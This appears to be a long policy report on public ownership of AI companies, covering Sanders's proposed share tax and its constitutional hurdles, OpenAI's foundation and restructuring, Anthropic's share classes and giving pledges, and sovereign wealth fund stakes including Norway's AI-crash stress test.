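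The estimate also assumes that the tax would not affect share prices. Current prices reflect what investors expect to earn when directors pursue profit and companies can raise capital cheaply. The bill would change both conditions. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, points out that the fund's representatives would have to pursue public goals even against a company's financial interests. Its conclusion that the fund would fail goes too far, since a company can accept some costs and stay very profitable. But buyers would pay less for shares in such a company, and the fund would bear half of any fall in value.

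Share prices could also fall for reasons unrelated to the bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier investment booms, from American canals in the 1830s to the internet in the 1990s, often ended in a crash. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth much more now than in June, but Intel, whose data-centre chips the tax would cover, has lost more than half its value since its June peak.

Sanders's office says that if values fall, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The Treasury would indeed lose no money it had spent, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the $14 trillion fell to $7 trillion, the fund would have $3.5 trillion, and a payment of $1,000 would fall to about $500.

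### Who would bear the cost

Diluting pension funds and retirement accounts would take some money from the ordinary Americans the bill is meant to help, a concern Axios raises. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A family with $50,000 in a fund that follows the index has about $20,000 in those eight companies and would lose at most $10,000. Annual payments of $1,000 per person would make up that loss for a family of four in two and a half years.

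A retired couple with $1 million in the same fund could lose up to $200,000 and receive $2,000 a year, so they would probably never recover the loss. Actual losses would be smaller, since much of what Apple or Amazon does is not AI. Most of the burden would fall on rich households, which own most shares even when retirement accounts are included. But members of public pension plans would also bear some of it, and their governments might have to raise contributions.

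### Would the courts allow it?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. If the courts ruled that the Sanders tax was a taking, the government would have to buy the shares at market value, perhaps $7 trillion, instead of collecting them as a tax.

*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the Sanders bill would plainly be a taking, because shares are property and seizing only half of them is still a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building's owner give up a small piece of roof for a cable box. The post adds that if Congress could avoid paying compensation by calling a seizure a tax, it could take over someone's house as a tax payable in land-use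 rights.

The post appeared two weeks before Sanders released the bill's text, which requires companies to issue new shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares dilutes the value of existing shares without confiscating them. Ordinary taxes also reduce the value of shares, and the government owes no compensation for that. But a court could look past the form, because the owners would lose half their claim on the company and half their votes, just as they would if the government collected existing shares instead.

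Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on a 1929 case, *Leonard v. Earle*, as precedent for taxes paid in goods. The Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds.

In a later defence of the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz note that the Court treated the shells, like cash, as ordinary articles of commerce. They believe listed shares would qualify too, though no court has ruled on this.

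A more recent case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), points the other way. The federal government used to make raisin growers hand over part of their crop to keep prices up, and in one season it demanded 47 percent. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking. Suggs (2023) contrasts *Horne* with a 1904 decision, *McCray*, in which the Court wrote that the taxing power has no limits except those the Constitution states. The raisin programme was not a tax, so *Horne* doesn't settle the question. But the Court also said that the oyster case did not help the government, because Maryland's wild oysters belonged to the state, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers.

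That distinction makes the bill's opening claim, that AI is "a public resource" built from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, legally important. If a court agreed, the comparison between AI and Maryland's oysters would be stronger. The Volokh Conspiracy replies that almost everything people make depends on earlier knowledge, and that writers whose work AI companies copied illegally should sue for damages. Thomson Reuters reports DeHaven's related objection that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

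Bearer-Friend and Polcz also quote a scholar's summary of how courts tell taxes from takings. A charge looks like a tax when it falls on a broad group with common characteristics, and more like a taking when it attaches to particular property or pays for a particular purpose. The Sanders tax covers a broad class of companies, but they must pay it in one kind of property, their own shares, which go into a dedicated fund. Letting companies pay in cash instead, as Bruenig's plan did, would make it look more like a tax.

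The other constitutional problem concerns "direct" taxes, which Congress must divide among the states by population. No share tax could meet this rule, because a state with 3 percent of Americans would have to supply 3 percent of the revenue even if it had no AI companies. The rule doesn't apply to income taxes, which the Sixteenth Amendment exempts, or to excise taxes, which fall on activities. The bill therefore calls its charge an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity".

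A 1911 Supreme Court decision gives the excise label some support. Decided before the Sixteenth Amendment, it upheld a tax on corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves expect people to view the share tax as a property tax in economic effect, and courts have usually treated general property taxes as direct taxes.

The same dispute surrounds taxes on personal wealth. Turley (2026), a law professor writing about Sanders's separate tax on billionaires, argues that the Constitution bars any federal wealth tax. A Hoover Institution essay describes how law professors defended Senator Elizabeth Warren's wealth tax as constitutional, citing a 1796 decision that upheld a tax on carriages and a later one about inheritance tax. In 2024 the Supreme Court expressly left the question open.

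Neither side can be sure of winning, but the bill is hard to defend because it combines a 50 percent rate, payment only in shares and voting control. A smaller tax that companies could pay in cash would stand a better chance.

### Prospects from January 2027

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee the same day. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, lists only one sponsor. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to introduce it again after the new one meets in January 2027.

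Democrats won both houses in November, which makes a hearing more likely, but President Trump can still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Trump has said he likes the idea of a public stake, but Axios reported in June that he was discussing voluntary stakes, not a compulsory tax.

Democrats are divided too. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping rules. Some House Democrats, including Representative Greg Casar, prefer a cash tax on major AI companies, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Its rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and the money would fund jobs in areas such as housing construction. A cash tax would not require separating companies and would avoid most of the constitutional problems, though companies could pass some of it on to customers.

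The bill may have more influence as an opening demand than as law. *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, published by the free-market think tank R Street, warns that the bill could make milder plans for public ownership easier to pass. No president who supports a compulsory share tax could take office before January 2029. By then pension and index funds will probably hold much more of Anthropic and SpaceX, so more voters would pay the tax through those funds.

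## Shares held by nonprofit foundations, and founders who keep control

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has owned about a quarter of OpenAI since October 2025, under an arrangement that did not require a vote in Congress. Its shares are not a public stake, but it must use its wealth for charitable purposes, and it chooses the company's directors. At Anthropic, control is separate from the money for public purposes. A trust that cannot profit from Anthropic elects most of the company's directors, and the founders control most of the other votes. The money for public purposes depends on a company-owned fund and the founders' promises.

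### What OpenAI's nonprofit gave up and received

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The subsidiary's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Later investors were to have lower limits, and any profit beyond the limits belonged to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's reorganisation on 28 October 2025 removed the limits on investors' returns. All shareholders now own ordinary stock that gains value in proportion to the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 percent of the new operating company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, which was reportedly entitled to about 49 percent of OpenAI's profits under an earlier deal, took roughly 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent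 stake*. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The foundation also received a warrant that pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, an average of 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that target when the warrant expires, the more shares the foundation gets. It gets nothing if the price passes the target earlier but falls back below it by then.

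The OpenAI Foundation's power over the company comes from a separate share, called Class N. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this share gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. It also gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits that has campaigned against the restructuring. They point out that the foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

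The most recent official valuation of the foundation's holdings comes from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. The holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion of OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the newspaper.

The holdings are almost certainly worth more now. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion. Aguilar and Bracy still put the stake at 26 percent in July 2026, but later share sales have probably diluted it. If new investors had received a tenth of the company, for example, the foundation would have 23.4 percent, worth about $293 billion.

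### A capped claim against a fixed percentage

Whether the foundation got a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that the limits on all investors added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually produced a total value of V trillion dollars for its owners, the nonprofit would have received nothing up to $1 trillion and V − 1 above that. Now it receives 0.26 × V. The two amounts are equal when

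V − 1 = 0.26 × V, which gives V = 1 / 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under a $1 trillion limit | Foundation's part at 26 percent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion | +$130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion | +$260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion | About zero |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion | −$480 billion |
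| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | −$2.7 trillion |

Investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion at the time of the exchange, which made the nonprofit's 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit's old claim would have paid nothing at that value, but it could still have been worth more than the stake, because a valuation is an average over many possible futures. Suppose investors saw a 10 percent chance that OpenAI would be worth $5 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it would be worth nothing. The average would still be $500 billion, but the old claim would have been worth 10 percent of $4 trillion, or $400 billion, about three times as much as the stake. The more OpenAI's valuation depended on a small chance of enormous profits, the more the nonprofit gave up.

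This is the basis for the complaint that the charity lost most in the outcomes where sharing matters most. If AI companies came to earn much of what people now earn by working, OpenAI's outcome would probably be one of those near the bottom of the table, and $2.7 trillion that would have gone to the nonprofit would go to Microsoft, employees and other investors. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter signed by former OpenAI employees and others in 2025, listed the limits on investors' profits among the safeguards the public stood to lose.

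The warrant would return some of this money. If OpenAI issued no more shares, the warrant would start to pay only when the company was worth around $5 trillion, ten times its $500 billion valuation. To restore the full $4 trillion, the warrant would have to give the foundation another 54 percent of the company, but OpenAI promises only "significant additional equity".

OpenAI replies that the foundation now has money it can use much sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". AGI here means AI about as capable as people at most work. OpenAI also says it needed the new structure to raise capital and keep staff. When the company announced its plan in May 2025, Altman argued that limits on profit had made sense when one developer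 seemed likely to dominate AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors.

This is partly convincing, because investors might have refused to finance OpenAI under the old limits, and a large claim on a company that runs out of money is worth little. But in the $5 trillion case, the foundation gets less than a third of what it would have received before. The new structure would have to make that outcome about three times as likely for the foundation to expect as much from it as before. Altman's point about competition also weakens the case for removing the limits. If competition kept OpenAI's profits modest, investors would never reach the limits and would gain little from their removal.

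Aguilar and Bracy also object that no independent appraiser confirmed that the foundation received fair value. They think a court or regulator could make OpenAI hand over more shares. OpenAI says the foundation's directors had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Without a published valuation of the old claim, outsiders have no good way to check whether 26 percent was enough.

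### What the foundation has pledged and paid

The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest American charity by assets. Its first big promise was $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI. The foundation did not set a timetable. In January 2026 OpenAI declined to say when it would spend the money, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

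OpenAI's actual giving started small, with $7.5 million of grants in 2024. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025 percent of its assets at the end of that year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the early grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources.

Giving increased sharply in 2026. The foundation approved $1 billion of grants in about eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Even the full $1 billion is only 4 percent of the original pledge. Still, few charities could have built the staff to spend billions carefully within a year, and much of the early criticism predates this increase.

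The foundation's wealth is also hard to spend. It consists almost entirely of shares in one unlisted company that loses money, so the foundation has to find private buyers to raise a large amount of cash. OpenAI's planned share offering would make selling easier. EyesOnOpenAI wants the foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. The foundation would give up some future profit by diversifying, but Class N would keep it in control of the board whatever else it sold.

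Grants can also make critics cautious, but PICO California, a community organising network in the coalition, told the Chronicle that its $450,000 grant came with no unusual restrictions on its advocacy. It planned to keep pressing the foundation. OpenAI also subpoenaed the internal communications of several nonprofits, including other coalition members, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk, and some of them saw this as intimidation.

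### Who can hold the foundation to its purpose

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, not a private foundation. American law is much stricter about private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. They generally have to spend about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, while public charities have no such minimum. On $167 billion, 5 percent would be more than $8 billion a year.

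A private foundation and its insiders also cannot normally hold more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock between them. A private foundation with 26 percent of OpenAI would probably have to sell part of its stake. Public charity status therefore lets the OpenAI Foundation keep a large stake in a company it controls and decide how much to give away. It must still use its assets for charitable purposes and may not enrich insiders.

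Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for misusing its money. State attorneys general do so on their behalf. For OpenAI, these are the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. After nearly a year of talks, both approved the restructuring with conditions. Aguilar and Bracy write that California's approval depended on binding commitments that the foundation would continue to operate as a genuine nonprofit. The state's attorney general also confirmed to them that an investigation of OpenAI was still open.

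This gives the public a real but indirect protector. Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, but a Texan who thinks the foundation is failing in its mission can't vote for or against either official. An attorney general can go to court if the directors break the law or their commitments, but would find it much harder to win a case over slow giving, because the law sets no minimum.

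The foundation's directors have little independence from the company. The foundation had eight directors after the restructuring, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the foundation's safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that one of the seven would give up their company seat within a year, which would still leave six of the eight on both boards.

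The foundation has the formal power to dismiss any company director at any time, but most of the people who would make that decision would be dismissing themselves or their colleagues. This overlap also affects decisions about selling shares, because six or seven of the people deciding would have duties to both the foundation and the company. A foundation concerned only with its charitable work might sell $20 billion of shares as soon as OpenAI was listed, but a company director would worry that such a large sale would push down the price and alarm other investors.

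OpenAI says that shared directors prevent "fragmented governance" and ensure that its mission and commercial success advance together. Orson Aguilar asked the Chronicle whether the organisation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state required them to preserve their charitable assets for the public. The deals created the California Endowment and other foundations, each with its own board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation argues that OpenAI has abandoned that model. The comparison is imperfect because those foundations didn't have to keep a company to a safety mission. But OpenAI could have given its foundation the powers it has now and still filled the foundation's board with people who had no role at the company.

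### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its share offering, describes five classes of stock, only two of which carry any claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, at most 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
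| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares give holders a financial stake but no votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, and the company describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, security specialist Richard Fontaine and physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat is empty, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

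If Anthropic's value rose by $100 billion, the trust would gain nothing, while the OpenAI Foundation would gain up to $26 billion from the same rise at OpenAI. The trustees therefore have less financial reason to favour growth over safety. But the trust has no profits to give away, so it can benefit the public only through the directors it chooses. It has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

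Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. The founders' Class F share decides most shareholder votes and elects the directors the trust does not choose, and new stock cannot dilute its voting power. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

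Investors who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange get almost no say in shareholder votes. The company's offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold for about $94 billion, including all the shares the banks had the option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. A sovereign wealth fund that bought Class A shares would have just as little influence.

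### Giving away the money but not the votes

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The founders held about $99 billion of stock at the last private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offer price (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*).

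Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. If they all kept their promise to give away most of their wealth, they would together have about 336 million shares left, less than 2 percent of Anthropic. They would lose almost no power, because they would still control 50.1 percent of general votes.

Nobody can force the founders to give away what they have pledged. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. A founder could change their mind, or give to a charity that another founder considers useless. These pledges are therefore much weaker than the Windfall Clause of 2019, which was to be a binding contract.

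Separately, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5 percent of the company's shares, subject to shareholders' approval. The filing eight days later put the fund's holding at 846.8 million Class N shares, worth roughly $74 billion at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November.

Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would permit five additions and bring the fund to 15 percent. If each is measured from the original baseline, it would permit 18 and bring the fund to 41 percent. Either way, the fund's percentage would grow with the company's success, as the nonprofit's did under OpenAI's old limits. But Anthropic's board decides whether to make the increases,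 whereas OpenAI's foundation has a contractual right to the shares from its warrant.

The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic says this structure will let the fund choose among different forms of giving. It might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and Anthropic mentions workers who lose out from AI as a possible concern. The fund cannot use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, but the charity rules that bind the OpenAI Foundation do not ordinarily apply to a company's subsidiary. Anthropic's shareholders still indirectly own whatever the fund has not given away.

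Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company says the fund and earlier pledges would commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. The founders' pledges and the fund's initial shares account for about 12 percentage points of this, and the rest would have to come from other pledges.

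### What Danish foundations show

Charities control some of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. The closest parallel to OpenAI is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about 28 percent of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but 77 percent of the votes. The foundation spends its income from the company and other investments on scientific research and health programmes. This shows that a charity can control a highly profitable company for decades and give away large sums.

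Critics of OpenAI told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and gives large, predictable amounts each year. The contrast with OpenAI is clear in giving but has become weaker in independence. In November 2025 the foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's independent directors, and its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024. The episode shows that a foundation can intervene forcefully when it thinks a board is failing, and that a charity can lose a lot when most of its wealth depends on one company.

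Research on Danish companies suggests that foundations make patient owners. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Part of the difference may come from selection, since founders are more likely to leave a healthy company to a foundation than a failing one.

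An earlier study bears more directly on OpenAI. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They found that companies performed better where the foundation's leadership was more separate from the company's management. They suggest that this distance helps a foundation's directors judge the company as outside owners would.

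The study measures an association, so it can't prove that separate boards caused the better results. Well-run foundations may be more likely to choose separate boards. But the finding is still evidence against OpenAI's claim that shared directors serve the company best. A foundation board with fewer company directors would also be freer to sell shares to fund its charitable work. Neither Danish study measured how much the public gained. A profitable company gives its foundation more to spend, but the foundation still decides who gets the money.

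### What citizens can claim

Bell describes a nonprofit's assets as belonging to the public. This fairly describes their purpose, but citizens have none of an owner's rights over them. They can't vote for the OpenAI Foundation's directors, sell part of its stake or demand a payment. The foundation meets its legal duty if it spends the money on medical research, even if it pays citizens nothing.

The foundation could pay people directly, but the amounts would be modest. Under a 5 percent payout rule, $167 billion would provide about $24 a year for each US resident. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and splitting the same money among everyone on Earth would give each person about $1. Equal payments to rich and poor might also be hard to defend as charity. A research grant that helped cure a common disease could easily be worth more to people than either payment.

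Charitable ownership can therefore benefit citizens without giving them a legal claim to the money. The attorneys general can protect the OpenAI Foundation's assets from misuse, but no one outside Anthropic has similar power over its founders' pledges. Citizens would need a law or a binding agreement to turn either company's promises into a right to regular payments.

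## Shares bought by sovereign wealth funds

A government can buy shares in AI companies instead of taxing them or waiting for them to give something away. Several states have done this through sovereign wealth funds, and most of the developers they chose are American.

### Funding rounds, listed shares and data centres

An unlisted company sells shares in funding rounds to investors it chooses. These investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold at a low price. A large investor can also ask for regular financial reports or a board seat, and the company is more likely to agree if it badly needs the money.

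A state fund that buys listed shares gets the same published accounts and the same votes per share as a private saver. Those votes have little influence at the AI companies. The founders' special share decides most general votes at Anthropic, and Elon Musk controls more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026).

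A fund can also own part of a data centre and rent it to an AI company. Suppose it pays $2 billion for 40 percent of a $5 billion data centre, and the rent leaves $500 million a year after expenses. The fund's share is $200 million, a 10 percent annual return. It receives the same amount even if the AI company triples in value, and if the company goes bankrupt, the fund keeps its part of the building and looks for another tenant. The fund can see the data centre's accounts and help run it, but has no vote in the AI company.

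### Who has bought into the developers

Abu Dhabi's technology investment firm, MGX, has used all of these routes. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a state investment company, and the AI company G42. MGX has invested in the rivals Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and it bought more Anthropic shares in the November offering, as Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. With partners, it also bought the American company Aligned Data Centers and is planning a large computing site in France with the developer Mistral.

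The table lists the main foreign state investors. Varghese gives the MGX figures. The entry for the Qatar Investment Authority comes from Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) describes the position of GIC, which manages Singapore's reserves. Singapore also owns the investment company Temasek. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company.

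| State investor | Developer | Known dates and amounts |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, then joined a $65 billion round and the November share offering |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Already an investor when it joined the $65 billion round |
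| Humain, Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion in February 2026, shortly before xAI became part of SpaceX |
| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic | Co-led the $30 billion round; one of the largest investors in November 2026 |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | Joined the $30 billion round |

Except for Humain's $3 billion, these amounts are the totals that all investors put into each round. The funds seldom disclose their own contributions, so citizens of Qatar or Singapore can't easily find out how much of Anthropic their state owns.

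The only result MGX has published is the figure it gave Bloomberg for its Anthropic stake, an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November. By 23 November, two trading days later, the price had fallen about 10%, to $87.64. Because the stake was worth at least as much as the gain, the fall reduced its value by about $2 billion or more.

The Chinese state invests mainly in domestic developers. Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) describes how far state money now shapes the country's technology sector. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, raised nearly $16 billion in a round that included some of the most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial,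 Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among its investors.

China also has a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, more than $8 billion. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) reports that an official said on 19 October that the fund had already invested in a number of good projects, but named no companies or amounts. State money has not displaced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who led an earlier funding round himself and kept control of the company, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The Chinese government may not need shareholder votes, because it has other ways to influence a Chinese company.

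Foreign state money has drawn criticism in the United States. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, asks how Anthropic can campaign to keep AI away from repressive governments while Abu Dhabi's rulers own part of it. Abu Dhabi has no obvious way to direct Anthropic through its shares, but a company that hopes for more investment has a reason to keep the investor happy, especially when other money is scarce. In November, as OpenAI was struggling to meet its fundraising target, the Chinese outlet 头部财经 reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates would probably be the largest contributors to its new round (*阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场*, 2026, carried by Sina).

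### How Norway's fund differs

Norway's oil fund is the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, with about $2.3 trillion. It owns an average of 1.5 percent of every listed company, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). Its rules generally stop it from holding more than 10 percent of a company's votes. Ministers don't pick companies, but the Finance Ministry sets an index, a list of thousands of companies weighted by size, that Norges Bank, the central bank, has to follow closely.

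The fund publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. In November 2025, it announced that it would vote against a Tesla pay package for Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. Norwegians could therefore see their fund's position before the meeting, but the package passed with more than three-quarters of the vote.

Politicians can still influence the fund by changing its rules. In the same month, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical guidelines under which the fund divests from companies, partly because ministers feared that the guidelines might force it to sell its shares in American technology giants such as Amazon and Microsoft.

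The fund follows an index, so it buys companies when they join that index. Before SpaceX listed, the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said it would probably have to buy a small stake and might make or lose money, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen*. By 30 June the fund owned 0.05 percent of SpaceX, worth $1.22 billion. This is far below its usual 1.5 percent because the index counts only shares available to trade. SpaceX had sold about 4 percent of its shares, and 1.5 percent of that is 0.06 percent of the company.

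By the same arithmetic, Norway's fund would own 0.09 percent of Anthropic, which sold about 6 percent of its shares. That stake would be worth about $1.4 billion at the offer price, or $250 for each Norwegian. An index fund therefore gets very little of a company whose founders and early investors keep most of the shares.

Norway also missed the years when Anthropic and OpenAI grew fastest. Its fund may buy unlisted shares only if the company's board has expressed an intention to seek a listing. Norges Bank asked the ministry to relax this condition in *Access to invest in unlisted companies seeking a listing*. In 2024 the government refused a broader request to invest in private companies, citing higher fees, less transparency and the need for wide political agreement, as The Edge Malaysia reported. Shares bought in Anthropic's $30 billion round, at a valuation of $380 billion, were worth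 roughly three and a half times as much at the November offer price.

### What an AI crash would cost Norway

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has a lot of money in AI, although it owns only a small percentage of each company. At mid-year it held 1.28 percent of Nvidia, a stake worth $62 billion, or about three times MGX's gain on Anthropic. Technology makes up roughly a third of the fund's shares, according to DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026). Shares were 72.1 percent of the fund on 30 June, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026* (2026), so about 24 percent of the fund was in technology. Its eight largest shareholdings, all in technology companies, made up 20 percent of the fund at the end of 2025, according to the pensions magazine IPE (2026).

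These figures include technology companies that have little to do with AI. They also leave out companies in other industries whose share prices depend on AI, a problem Norges Bank raises in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026).

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates what the fund would lose if spending on AI failed to make the economy more productive. In this scenario, investors expect less profit and demand a higher return for holding shares, and the damage spreads as people feel poorer and borrowing becomes harder. Central banks cut interest rates, which raises the value of bonds.

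| Part of the fund | Value at the end of 2025 | Change | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 billion kroner | −53 percent | −7,888 billion |
| Bonds | 5,655 billion kroner | +10 percent | +582 billion |
| Property and other real assets | 853 billion kroner | −16 percent | −133 billion |
| Whole fund | 21,286 billion kroner | −35 percent | −7,439 billion |

The loss would be about 1.3 million kroner for each Norwegian, or $140,000 at mid-2026 exchange rates. A similar test a year earlier produced a loss of 18 percent. The newer scenario was harsher because AI spending had grown and the market had come to depend more on a few companies. The fund deliberately models unlikely and severe events, so neither test is a forecast.

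A loss of this size would affect the national budget, because withdrawals from the fund pay for about a quarter of it. In an August speech, *The finance speech Arendalsuka 2026* (2026), Tangen told Norwegians that if the fund fell by 40 percent, they would have 40 percent less to spend.

The fund's decline in the autumn was much milder. It lost about $30 billion in the third quarter, mostly on bonds (Euronews, *World's largest wealth fund posts $30bn loss as rising rates hit bonds*, 2026). By 6 November, it had lost more than $160 billion, or 8 percent, in just over four months, mainly because American shares had dropped (Money.pl, *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości*, 2026).

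Norway could limit its holding in each company, but Norges Bank advised against this in September. It calculated how the global index would have performed since 1994 if each company's weight had been capped. The index returned 8.80 percent a year without a cap. It would have returned 8.67 percent with a cap of 0.25 percent per company, leaving about 4 percent less money after 32 years, and 8.82 percent with a cap of 3 percent. These differences are small and come from a period in which the largest American companies did unusually well, so they are weak evidence about the next 30 years.

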